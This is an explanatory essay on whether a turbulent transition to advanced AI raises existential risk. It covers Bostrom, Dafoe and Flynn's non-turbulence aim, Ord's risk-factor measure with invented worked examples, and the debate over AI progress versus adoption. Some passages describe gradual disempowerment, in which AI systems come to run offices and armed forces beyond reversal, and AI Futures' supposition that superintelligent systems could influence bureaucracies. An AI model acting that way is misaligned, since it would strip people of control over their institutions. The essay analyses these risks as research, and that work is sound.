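# Turbulence in the transition to advanced AI as a risk factor for catastrophe and for the long-run future

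## What a turbulent transition means

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from assisting people to doing most economically and militarily important work. Turbulence is change in technology, livelihoods and power that happens faster than institutions can adapt, making agreements, plans and public order unreliable. Some researchers think that turbulence raises the chance of catastrophe and that, even if humanity survives, it may lead to a worse civilisation than a smooth transition to the same technology would have.

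The worry starts from how large a change these researchers expect. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, in the handbook chapter *AI Governance* (2022), gives two current definitions of "transformative AI": AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, offers a more concrete picture in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He asks readers to imagine a country of some 50 million people appearing around 2027, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to work many times faster than ordinary humans. Three of the five worries he then lists concern hostile acts by the AI systems or by people who misuse them. The other two would arise even if the new country were entirely peaceful. It might cause mass unemployment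 or concentrate wealth, and the rapid change its work brought might destabilise societies.

Those last two worries are about how the transition happens, rather than what the machines can do at the end of it. Suppose machines that can do nearly all human work arrive in the same year in two possible histories. In the first, governments revise their tax systems, labour laws and arms agreements along the way. In the second, the old arrangements lapse before anyone has replaced them, and several governments fight over who will own the machines. Both histories end with the same technology, but in the second, different people hold power and many others are dead. At the extreme, the second might also contain an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects.

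### Reducing turbulence as an aim of policy

Dafoe had worked on the idea earlier with Nick Bostrom and Carrick Flynn at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. They first circulated their paper in 2016, and an early version was titled *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. According to a reader's notes, the paper was significantly edited in 2018, so the passage on turbulence may date only from then. The final version is *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020).

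The three assume, without arguing for it, that this century may bring machines far more intelligent than humans and cheap enough to replace almost all human labour, with economic growth perhaps several orders of magnitude faster than today's. They do not choose an ethical theory but ask in which direction this prospect should shift a policymaker's priorities, whatever those priorities were before. They liken the answer to a vector field, a diagram with an arrow at every possible starting point. On turbulence, they therefore claim only that a government should give stability more weight in these circumstances than it would in ordinary times.

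Bostrom and colleagues argue that a machine intelligence revolution would bring change so large and quick that existing institutions would struggle with it. Earlier agreements might weaken because they were written for circumstances that no longer hold, and long-range planning would become harder. People and governments would then miss out on gains from coordinating. Within a country, the loss could come from bad regulation rushed through or from good regulation that fails to keep up with events. They think the risk may be greater between countries, where governing institutions are weaker, there is less cultural cohesion, and a well-considered norm or treaty usually takes years or decades to conceive and put in place.

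Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two forms the loss could take. One is a temporary reduction in welfare, such as a slump or ten years of badly designed rules, followed by recovery. The other is a greater risk of worse long-term outcomes, which is a much more serious claim because it needs some reason why the damage would outlast the disturbance. Two concepts supply that reason. Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. Lock-in means that values, institutions or rulers become so firmly fixed that later generations cannot change them. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe one way lock-in could happen, although they do not present it as an effect of turbulence. Automated security and surveillance could let a regime sustain itself without the support of the wider elite or the public. A faction that took power in a confused decade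 might then never have to give it up. They do not estimate how likely any of this is. They say only that the losses "could" take these forms, and they cite no historical case in which this happened.

Bostrom and his two colleagues derive from this argument an aim they call non-turbulence. A development path meets this aim if it avoids excessive losses from chaos and conflict, and if political systems keep order, adapt successfully and soften the socially disruptive effects. They also list "expeditious progress" among their aims, which includes advancing AI quickly so that people get the benefits in good time. They evidently do not regard quick progress and low turbulence as opposites, though they do not say how far a government could achieve both.

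Bostrom and colleagues also discuss turbulence when they consider how wealth and influence are distributed, where they fear two kinds of change. "Concentration" means that wealth or influence becomes more unequal, in the extreme case until one person, firm or nation controls everything. "Permutation" means that present wealth and influence no longer predict future wealth and influence. Investors can normally protect themselves against permutation by diversifying, but they see several obstacles to that in a very quick transition. Some assets, such as young companies that operate in secret, are not for sale to most people. A country committed to one industry cannot easily hedge against that industry's collapse. By the time a new class of asset has shown its value, others have already taken much of the gain.

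This second argument is weaker than the first in one respect, which is partly conceded in a footnote to the paper. If everyone were randomly assigned a stranger's position in life, those who started poor would gain on average, leaving aside the social disruption. Permutation is bad for incumbents and for people who value continuity for its own sake. Failed coordination, by contrast, shrinks the total, so people with very different politics have a reason to avoid it.

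Dafoe's essay *AI governance* (2020) ties turbulence more closely to catastrophe. It describes a "general turbulence" among countries, firms and social groups that can break down social bargains, disrupt relationships, tempt actors into gambits for advantage and lower trust. This could make a systemic war more likely and leave humanity less able to act together against other global dangers. The essay discusses turbulence alongside shifts of power between states, as one of several examples of pathways to existential risk or of "risk factors", conditions that make catastrophes from other causes more likely.

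Two years later, Dafoe's handbook chapter sorted extreme risks from AI into four clusters. The first is "inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism". The others are war between great powers, the problems of controlling and aligning AI systems (getting them to pursue what their users intend), and the erosion of values through competition. The chapter moves power shifts to the cluster on war, which leaves mostly domestic problems in the first. These are a falling share of income for labour, polarised and manipulable public debate, and shocks that destabilise the social order and open the way to radical alternatives, including a totalitarianism that surveillance and autonomous weapons make harder to overthrow. "Turbulence" therefore covered relations between states in 2020 and mainly problems within them in 2022, and Dafoe did not define it in either text. By early 2026 a wiki on AI risk listed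 "transition turbulence" as a separate factor, though this shows only how the term is used.

### Change measured against adaptation

The best candidate for what these usages have in common is a mismatch between how fast circumstances change and how fast institutions can adapt. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes such a mismatch. By Amodei's account, AI models went in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The United States Congress can take several years to act on a single matter. Amodei sells AI and has a stake in how governments regulate it, but the point about Congress does not depend on any view about AI.

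The speed of AI progress alone does not determine whether a transition is turbulent, because turbulence also depends on how fast institutions adapt. Let *c* be the number of arrangements (laws, treaties, contracts, professional rules) that new circumstances make obsolete in a year, and let *a* be the number that institutions can repair or replace in a year. Whenever *c* is greater than *a*, the backlog of obsolete arrangements grows by *c* − *a* every year. To use invented numbers, a society with *c* = 40 and *a* = 50 is changing four times as fast as one with *c* = 10 and *a* = 5, but only the slower society accumulates a backlog, which reaches 50 after ten years. Turbulence begins when the backlog is so large, or contains such important items, that people can no longer rely on agreements, plans and public order. The size of the backlog is only a rough measure, since one lapsed arms treaty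 may matter more than a thousand outdated job descriptions.

A society can reduce turbulence in two ways. One is to raise *a*. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline, and proposes that regulators set standards now for accepting AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. The other is to lower *c*. Amodei came to favour this approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which argues that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models so that the prevention of risks "has time to keep up". The newsletter writer Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump refused any slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the idea an attempt to curb China's development of AI.

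The value of *a* also differs between problems. Dafoe argues that adaptation becomes harder the further a new issue lies from any existing institution that is competent and legitimate. Driverless cars are a fairly easy case, since traffic safety agencies can extend what they already do. As an example of failure, Dafoe notes that local libraries could offer free digital copies of every out-of-copyright book, and there are parties willing to do the scanning, but Congress has not managed to update the law that prevents it. That update would harm hardly anyone, so a slow pace of change does not guarantee that institutions will cope. Dafoe expects adaptation to be hardest where an issue touches a deep social conflict, because the parties then disagree about what success would be.

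Turbulence, as defined here, differs from several things that people easily confuse with it. Speed is only one of the two rates in the definition. Disruption is the displacement of existing jobs, firms and habits, and any technology with very general uses causes a good deal of it. Disruption contributes to *c*, but it need not make anything unreliable if the losers receive compensation and the rules keep up.

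It is better to treat conflict as a possible effect of turbulence, and sometimes a cause of it, than as part of its definition. If turbulence included war by definition, the claim that turbulence leads to war would be true by definition too, and no evidence could count against it. The non-turbulence aim of Bostrom and colleagues mentions "chaos and conflict" together, which is natural in a list of things to avoid, but a theory of causes has to separate conflict from turbulence and leave open how strongly the two are connected.

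A shock is a single event. In the encyclopaedia entry *Turbulence*, the theatre scholar Christopher Balme (2025) cites the word's meaning in the study of fluids, where motion at any point influences motion at distant points. He also quotes the historian Patricia Clavin, who wants policymakers to manage turbulence as a series of connected disturbances instead of treating each shock separately. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the virus was the shock, and Balme sees the turbulence in what followed, as governments closed borders and imposed lockdowns one after another, often copying each other. Institutions may be able to catch up after an isolated shock, even a severe one, before they face the next demand. Clavin adds that turbulence has also pushed people into new forms of cooperation, so the word should not imply that all its effects are bad.

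### Rosenau's turbulence in world politics

Political science had a theory of turbulence well before anyone applied the word to AI. The American scholar James Rosenau set it out in *Turbulence in World Politics* (1990), published as the Cold War was ending. In his definition, as quoted by Balme, turbulence begins only when "high complexity and high dynamism" engulf the basic parameters of world politics, the boundary conditions within which everything else fluctuates. This definition excludes the daily ups and downs of politics.

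*Le Nouvel ordre mondial* (Rosenau, 1992) describes a deep and lasting change in each of these three parameters. Individuals everywhere have become better at analysing public affairs. The structure of world politics has split into a world of states and a world of many other actors, such as corporations and ethnic groups, and neither dominates. Relations of authority, which link individuals to the bodies that claim their obedience, have gone into crisis.

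Rosenau's concept of turbulence resembles turbulence in the AI transition in that both concern changes in the framework of politics, not just busy periods within it, and both allow the framework to fail while politics still looks normal. Rosenau stresses that old habits of conduct persist after their foundations have shifted, which is why the Cold War order could begin to decay long before the Berlin Wall fell, and why nearly everyone was surprised in 1989. In the AI transition, a backlog of obsolete arrangements might likewise grow for years before anybody tested them and found that they no longer worked.

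But Rosenau distinguishes turbulence from disorder. He thinks the tensions between centralising and decentralising forces can themselves become institutions, so that a world can be permanently turbulent and still function. The two-rate definition is narrower because it requires adaptation to have failed. A world crowded with new actors, in which citizens challenge every authority but treaties and plans still hold, would be turbulent for Rosenau but not in the sense that matters for the claim about AI. Historical evidence of turbulence in Rosenau's sense therefore does not automatically apply to that claim.

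### Three invented cases

A good definition should classify difficult cases sensibly. The first case is a country in which AI takes over half of all office work within three years. The legislature foresaw this and passed a wage insurance scheme that pays out automatically when employment in a sector falls. The country's treaties contain review clauses, and its diplomats use them. Millions of people change occupation, and some are miserable about it, but courts enforce contracts and elections take place on schedule. This change is fast and highly disruptive but not turbulent. Perhaps no real country would prepare this well, but how often fast change brings turbulence is an empirical question that the definition should not settle.

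The second country changes slowly. Machines displace farm labour there over sixty years, and throughout that time two regions fight a civil war over an old question of land and religion. This is conflict without turbulence at first, because people can still respond to new technology as it arrives, and the war would have happened without it. But if the war destroys the courts and the civil service, the country's rate of adaptation falls towards zero, and then even slow technical change will exceed it. The definition does not make clear how to classify the years in between, and anyone measuring turbulence in a country at war would have to decide how much of the breakdown to attribute to change and how much to the fighting.

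In the last case nothing appears to go wrong. Over fifteen years officials, managers and voters hand one decision after another to AI systems, because the systems decide better and more cheaply. Each step is lawful and most are popular. Markets stay stable, governments keep their agreements, and public order holds. By the end people can no longer reverse any of these handovers, because the systems run the offices and armed forces that a reversal would require. Researchers call this kind of process gradual disempowerment, and if the loss of control were permanent, it could be an existential catastrophe.

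The third country's transition is not turbulent under this definition. It meets the first half, because institutions failed to keep pace with the technology and did not protect human control, but not the second, because agreements, plans and public order remained reliable throughout. Excluding such cases is useful because a concept that covered every way the transition could go badly could not help us ask whether turbulence makes it go worse. The case also shows that a government aiming only for a calm transition could have achieved one without protecting human control.

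## What makes turbulence a distinct risk factor

A breakdown of agreements and public order would be a disaster, but it would not by itself kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. If turbulence contributes to existential catastrophe, it does so by making some other danger worse, which would make it a risk factor. The philosopher Toby Ord defined this term and proposed a way to measure risk factors in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future.

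Ord uses "existential risk" to mean a threat that could itself destroy humanity or its long-term potential, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano. His leading example of a risk factor is war between great powers, which would lead governments to build more weapons and cooperate less on every other danger.

Climate change can be both a direct risk and a risk factor. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord puts the chance that it directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 0.1%. He guesses very roughly that it adds between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor, because it strains relations between countries and takes up problem-solving capacity that they need elsewhere.

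*The Precipice* measures a factor by how far total existential risk would fall without it. Let *X* be an existential catastrophe and *f* the level of the factor. The factor's contribution is then

Pr(*X* | *f* = status quo) − Pr(*X* | *f* = minimum).

For great-power war, the status quo is the present chance of war and the minimum is zero. Ord puts total existential risk over the next century at about one in six, and thinks roughly a tenth of it would disappear if great-power war were impossible. Great-power war therefore contributes one in sixty, or about 1.7 percentage points. This figure is in the same units as a direct risk, so he can compare the two, and he finds that war matters much more than asteroids. He took the approach from research on the global burden of disease, which divides ill health by illness and then estimates how much of the total would disappear if nobody smoked.

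Ord's figure of a tenth is a judgement, and he gives no calculation for it. A set of unsigned notes, *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, lists it among the claims the chapter supports poorly or not at all. Ord says that each direct risk in his table could easily be three times higher or lower. The forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, finds even that range surprisingly precise for such a subject. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance of a catastrophe directly due to war, which is a different quantity from Ord's tenth. Ord's method is more useful here than his number, because it shows that anyone who calls turbulence a risk factor has to estimate total risk as things stand and total risk with turbulence at its lowest.

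Ord suggests looking for risk factors among the things that put stress on humanity or on its ability to make good decisions. His examples include global economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown of the international order. He adds that even the threat of such things can create discord or panic. Turbulence is close to a breakdown of the international order, but stagnation is nearly its opposite, so his list doesn't support slower change in general.

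### AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, apply Ord's notion of a risk factor to AI systems that already existed or that developers had a clear path to building. They argue that AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe even if nobody builds a machine with human-level general intelligence. They trace how AI's effects on relations among states, companies and citizens, and on the information people receive, could lead to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental collapse, a lasting repressive regime or an AI system that pursues the wrong goals.

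One of these chains starts with the software that selects what people see on social media, which may polarise voters. Their representatives may then refuse to compromise, leaving the legislature unable to pass laws against any serious danger. Another starts with an AI arms race between two nuclear powers. If the race becomes military, it makes a first strike more likely. Even if it doesn't, it draws money and attention away from other threats. As a parallel, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention warnings during the Covid-19 pandemic that governments were losing sight of climate change and nuclear proliferation.

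Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen draw all the causal chains in one diagram and count how many sources of risk each effect of AI reaches. Tension between states affects five of the six. Changes in relations between states and citizens affect only one, through surveillance that could help a repressive regime last. They call any conclusion from such a count speculative at best, since the diagram doesn't show how strong each effect is. The count for domestic politics is also low partly because surveillance is the only change between states and citizens that they consider. Dafoe's domestic cluster of risks was much wider.

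Only some of these chains involve turbulence. Training a large model emits carbon however well institutions adapt, and polarisation could build up slowly in a country whose laws and treaties all work. Surveillance fits better because, as Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen observe, the technology has spread faster than the ethical and legal frameworks around it. They make a reasonable case that AI can act as a risk factor, but a case about turbulence must also show that the gap between change and adaptation causes some of the harm.

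### The argument in five premises

The full argument needs five premises:

1. Change during the AI transition will outrun the ability of institutions to adapt.
2. The resulting turbulence raises the chance of an existential catastrophe.
3. It does so beyond what the speed of progress and the technical danger of the AI systems already explain.
4. Turbulence worsens the long-run outcome even if no catastrophe happens.
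5. People can influence how turbulent the transition is.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn made claims close to the first and fourth premises in their paper on public policy, and Dafoe's 2020 essay asserted something like the second. A person can accept some premises and reject others. Someone who expects institutions to keep up may still agree that turbulence would be dangerous if it happened. Others may think that no amount of disorder could end humanity, but that a chaotic decade would leave it with worse rulers for a very long time.

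Effects on long-run quality can matter as much as effects on survival. Ord makes this point to 80,000 Hours while discussing a hotter Earth with much less habitable land. He doubts this would greatly reduce humanity's long-run potential, but says that if it cut that potential by half, it would be half as bad as an outright existential catastrophe.

The premise about influence matters because a large risk factor can still be a poor thing to work on. Ord warns that the idea of risk factors is "dangerous" for this reason. Almost anything worthwhile, such as better education, might reduce existential risk a little, so people could keep doing whatever they already cared about and call it risk reduction, while neglecting specific dangers that hardly anyone works on. He also notes that some factors are very large but almost everything affects them, so any one person's contribution is tiny. Turbulence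 could easily be such a factor, since tax law, arms control and the training of civil servants all affect it. Answering this objection requires naming measures that would make a noticeable difference.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the premises fit together and are not estimates. The value of the future runs from 0, for an existential catastrophe, to 1, for an ideal future that probably no transition would reach.

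| Turbulence | Chance | Risk of catastrophe | Value of the future if humanity avoids catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 4% | 0.60 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 8% | 0.50 |
| High | 0.2 | 20% | 0.35 |

The average risk is 0.3 × 4% + 0.5 × 8% + 0.2 × 20% = 9.2%. If turbulence were certain to be low, the risk would be 4%. With "low" as the minimum, turbulence contributes 5.2 percentage points on Ord's measure. High turbulence accounts for 3.2 of those points, although its probability is only 20%.

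To find the expected value of the future, multiply the chance of each level by the probability of avoiding catastrophe and by the value of what follows, and add up the results:

0.3 × 0.96 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.92 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.459.

With low turbulence for certain it would be 0.96 × 0.60 = 0.576. Turbulence therefore costs 0.117.

Turbulence causes this loss partly by making catastrophe more likely and partly by making surviving futures worse. If every surviving future were worth 0.60, turbulence would affect only survival, and the expected value would be 0.908 × 0.60 = 0.545, a loss of 0.031. The other 0.086 arises because the survivors of a rougher transition end up with a worse future. The split depends on the order of the calculation. If quality changes first and risk second, the shares are 0.096 for quality and 0.021 for catastrophe. Either way, most of the loss in this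 example comes from quality. If societies recover fully from shocks, the loss from turbulence is 0.031 instead of 0.117.

Anyone who fills in such a table must count each bad outcome only once. A permanent dictatorship might count as a catastrophe, which raises the risk, or as a poor future that humanity survives to see, which lowers the value, but not as both. The line between the two is partly a matter of convention. A future worth 0.35 is worth more than half of the 0.60 that a calm transition would bring. If it were worth much less and nobody could ever improve it, it would be an existential catastrophe and belong in that column.

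The table also assumes that less turbulence is always safer. *The Precipice* allows for variables that raise existential risk over part of their range and lower it over another. If moderate turbulence prompted governments to repair weak institutions, the middle row might be the safest. The right comparison would then be with the safest level of turbulence rather than the lowest.

### Cause or symptom

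The example also assumes that turbulence causes the differences between the rows. Even if turbulent AI transitions ended in catastrophe more often, turbulence itself might be harmless. Fast technical progress could be a confounder, meaning a common cause of both. It could produce turbulence and, by a separate route, catastrophe, for instance if companies released AI systems before anyone knew how to control them.

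Imagine a thousand worlds, again with invented numbers. Progress is fast in half of them and slow in the other half. Fast progress carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and slow progress a 3% risk, however turbulent the world is. Turbulence occurs in 80% of the fast worlds and 20% of the slow ones, so 400 of the turbulent worlds are fast and 100 are slow. On average, 60 of those fast worlds and 3 of the slow ones end in catastrophe, a rate of 63 in 500, or 12.6%. Of the calm worlds, 100 are fast and 400 are slow. On average, 15 of those fast worlds and 12 of the slow ones end in catastrophe, a rate of 27 in 500, or 5.4%.

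In this example, the risk is more than twice as high in turbulent worlds as in calm ones, but turbulence causes none of it. A government that reduced turbulence without changing the speed of progress would not lower the risk.

Ord's formula can give the wrong answer in such a case. The average risk is 9% across all thousand worlds and 5.4% in the calm ones, so subtracting would attribute 3.6 percentage points of risk to turbulence, when it actually contributes none. The formula works only if "*f* = minimum" means that somebody sets the factor to its minimum and leaves everything else alone, not that somebody learns the factor is at its minimum.

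Ord's descriptions of his estimate for war suggest both readings. In the interview he imagines pressing a button that rules out great-power war. In the book he asks how much risk would disappear "if you knew that the great powers would not go to war". Someone who knew this would also have evidence that governments were going to behave sensibly, and could reasonably worry less about pandemics and AI as well. Some of the tenth that Ord attributes to war may reflect this evidence, and pressing the button would not remove that part of the risk.

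In a later update on climate change, Ord contrasts two reasons for lowering an estimate of risk. Efforts to deal with the threat have reduced emissions, which lowers the danger itself. Climate scientists have also narrowed the likely range for how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide, to between 2.5 and 4 degrees, which lowers the estimate without changing the climate. Likewise, evidence that a transition will be turbulent might be a reason to expect worse outcomes even if the turbulence would not cause them.

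A fairer test compares turbulent and calm worlds with the same speed of progress. In the invented case, the fast worlds have a 15% risk whether they are turbulent or calm, so the apparent effect of turbulence disappears. The comparison should also hold constant how dangerous the AI systems are and how good the governments are. An incompetent government adapts slowly and would probably handle a pandemic badly too, so its country might be both turbulent and unsafe without the turbulence causing much of the danger.

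An analyst could equally make the opposite mistake. If the risk in the same thousand worlds were 12% in every turbulent world and 3% in every calm one, whatever the speed of progress, the average risk would be 10.2% in the fast worlds and 4.8% in the slow ones. An analyst who recorded only speed would wrongly conclude that speed explained the danger and that turbulence added nothing. Speed does harm here only by causing turbulence, so a government that kept its institutions up to date could remove the extra risk without slowing the technology.

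The premise that turbulence adds to the risk is therefore a claim about worlds that change equally fast, have equally dangerous machines, and differ only in how turbulent they are. Nobody can observe such worlds, but one can ask whether each proposed route to catastrophe would still exist if institutions had kept up. An AI system that is hard to control because nobody understands its workings could be just as hard to control in an orderly world, so that difficulty alone doesn't support the premise. A war that starts because an arms treaty no longer covers the weapons in use would support it, because revising the treaty in time would have removed that reason to fight.

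### Renaming and double counting

Ord's comparison with disease suggests an answer to the possible objection that "turbulence" is only a new label for familiar dangers such as arms races, coups and careless engineering. Smoking is distinct from lung cancer, because many smokers never get the disease and some people who have never smoked do. Similarly, a turbulent transition might end well, and a calm one might end in catastrophe, as in the invented country that gradually handed its offices and armed forces to machines.

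This shows that the concept has some content of its own, but not that it is useful. Ord tells 80,000 Hours that one can pick anything imaginable and ask what would happen without it. "Human folly" would score extremely high on his measure, but no ministry could act on that result. Turbulence would be an equally useless concept if it covered every failure to cooperate. It needs to refer to something that several dangers have in common and that one set of measures could change.

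Biological weapons control illustrates what this could mean. A specialist might campaign for more money for the Biological Weapons Convention. Its annual budget was $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant, according to a comparison that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen take from Ord. Someone concerned with turbulence would ask why treaties on several technologies fall behind at once, and whether governments could agree on a quicker way to revise them all. If no such general remedies exist, the sceptic is right for practical purposes, and specialists should deal with each danger separately.

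The charge of double counting is partly correct, because adding the contribution of turbulence to those of war and AI does not give the total risk. Ord replies that risk factors overlap, so their contributions do not have to add up to the whole. Suppose that total risk is 10%, and that four percentage points of it come from wars that would break out only in a turbulent world. Removing turbulence, war, or both would remove the same four points. Four points is therefore the correct figure for each factor, but adding the two figures counts the same risk twice and gives eight.

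Turbulence should raise an estimate of total risk only if the estimate doesn't already account for it. Ord puts the chance that "unaligned" AI causes an existential catastrophe this century at about one in ten, but MichaelA points out in a post that Ord does not make clear which AI dangers this covers. It may or may not include systems that upset nuclear strategy as a by-product of doing what their users wanted. If Ord already had such disturbances in mind, turbulence accounts for part of his estimate and should not raise it. Someone who assumed an orderly world when estimating every danger should raise their total, as from 4% to 9.2% in the first example.

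A danger does not deserve extra weight merely because it is also a risk factor. *A critique of The Precipice*, written for an exercise in challenging influential texts, credits Ord with drawing attention to risk factors but raises a concern about how people will use the idea. In its example, one person prioritizes AI because it has the highest probability of causing a catastrophe. Another prioritizes nuclear war, partly because even a war that humanity survived would leave it more vulnerable to other threats. The concern is that each could choose whichever consideration suited them. On Ord's scale, both would estimate how much total risk would fall if the danger were absent, counting direct and indirect effects. They would then be arguing about the same quantity, although neither would have much data for estimating it.

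## Whether AI-driven change will outrun adaptation

The first premise depends on whether circumstances make existing arrangements obsolete faster than institutions repair them. Nobody has measured either rate directly. The evidence concerns how quickly AI systems gain abilities, how quickly people and organisations start using them, and how quickly governments respond. New abilities change little until somebody uses them, so much of the dispute is about adoption.

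### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI will probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The paper first compares the growth of human research effort, about 4% a year, with the growth in the number of AI systems of a given ability that companies can run. That number grows about 25-fold a year, or 2,400%, which is 600 times the human rate. It grows this fast because each year the systems become ten times cheaper to run and the hardware available for running them grows two and a half times.

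This makes only a modest difference while AI systems cannot do most of what researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to be able to do almost all the thinking in research within two decades, and perhaps well within one. After that, total research effort would grow roughly as fast as AI's contribution to it. In their conservative scenario, companies cannot make their training runs any larger, AI does not speed up its own improvement, and the other trends slow by about 30%. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in a decade.

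Progress would grow much less than research effort, because discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard growth model that includes both effects, in which the long-run pace of progress depends much more on how fast research effort grows than on its size. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need a 600-fold rise in effort over those ten years, which is slightly less than doubling every year. To allow for experiments and equipment that thinking cannot replace, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, the rise in effort is 1,000 times larger than this requirement.

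With such a margin, moderate errors in the growth rates hardly matter. The conclusion depends much more on whether AI matches human researchers at all, and on whether abundant thinking can make up for scarce experiments. The allowance for physical work is a guess. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation could advance rapidly even if medicine made no progress, and that abundant thinking would make each experiment more useful. That may be enough to sustain their average, but a century of progress mainly in mathematics and software would make fewer laws and treaties obsolete than a century of progress in every field.

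They also consider a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, and the improved systems then improve it faster. They think there are roughly even odds that this loop would make progress accelerate. That would make the transition even faster, but the conservative scenario does not depend on it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect institutions to struggle because technology would speed up while human thought and official timetables would not. If everything accelerated equally, the same history would happen sooner. They compare the uneven acceleration to living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within 24 hours would probably have been quite different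 and far riskier.

### What the measurements show

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This "time horizon" was doubling about every seven months when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote. They inferred that within three to six years AI could automate many tasks that take experts up to a month.

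The trend has since sped up. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction in March lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave 4.2 months for a stricter measure that requires an 80% success rate. On METR's usual measure, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated three years later. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.2 months, it would grow from 16 hours to 160 hours, a working month, in about fourteen months.

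However, METR could not confirm this with its current set of tasks, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) describes as unreliable for measurements above 16 hours. Success on a well-defined task is also weak evidence of competence at open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two pieces of unpublished machine-learning research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results in both cases. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that agents with long time horizons can still do poor research.

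### Why the effects may take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that even much better models would change society gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, which spread slowly and unevenly. The essay likens AI to electricity, so "normal" does not mean trivial. Their later guide to the essay adds that AI's social effects are hard to predict.

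Narayanan and Kapoor's theory has four stages. Developers give a model a new ability, companies build it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to take advantage of them. Faster research mainly shortens the first stage. The last stage often requires many people to agree, which they say is why air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

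Factory electrification shows how long this last stage can take. Owners gained the full benefit of electric power only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to follow the flow of materials. According to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), such transitions take decades or centuries from the first practical invention to the disappearance of the older technology.

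Safety concerns can cause further delays. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Hospitals have good reason to adopt such products slowly, and some knowledge can't be gained quickly without experimenting on people. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the need for real-world trials to limit AI development as well as adoption.

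Figures on adoption so far mostly fit this account. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, on an unchanged survey question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that pace, it would take more than four and a half years for half of all firms to adopt AI. In eight months, a time horizon that doubles every 4.2 months grows nearly fourfold.

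The Census figure could overstate or understate adoption. It counts a firm that uses AI for one minor task as an adopter, and it gives a small shop the same weight as a bank with thousands of programmers.

### The reply from AI Futures

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly surpasses humans. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), argues that they focus on the most cautious users when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions to buy and use a prediction tool, but a doctor can ask a chatbot a question without telling anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

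Narayanan and Kapoor read the medical evidence differently. Most doctors in an American Medical Association survey reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. The surveys that found 76% and 12% for such similar behaviour must differ in whom they asked or what they counted, and neither figure measures how often the AI's answer changed a treatment.

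In the more important part of the reply, AI Futures expects the early users who matter most to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, whatever everyone else does. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and can immediately use a new model to build the next. This would let AI abilities grow very quickly while most offices hardly changed. AI Futures then supposes that superintelligent systems could help remove the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. This claim is much weaker, since a legislature or a court might refuse.

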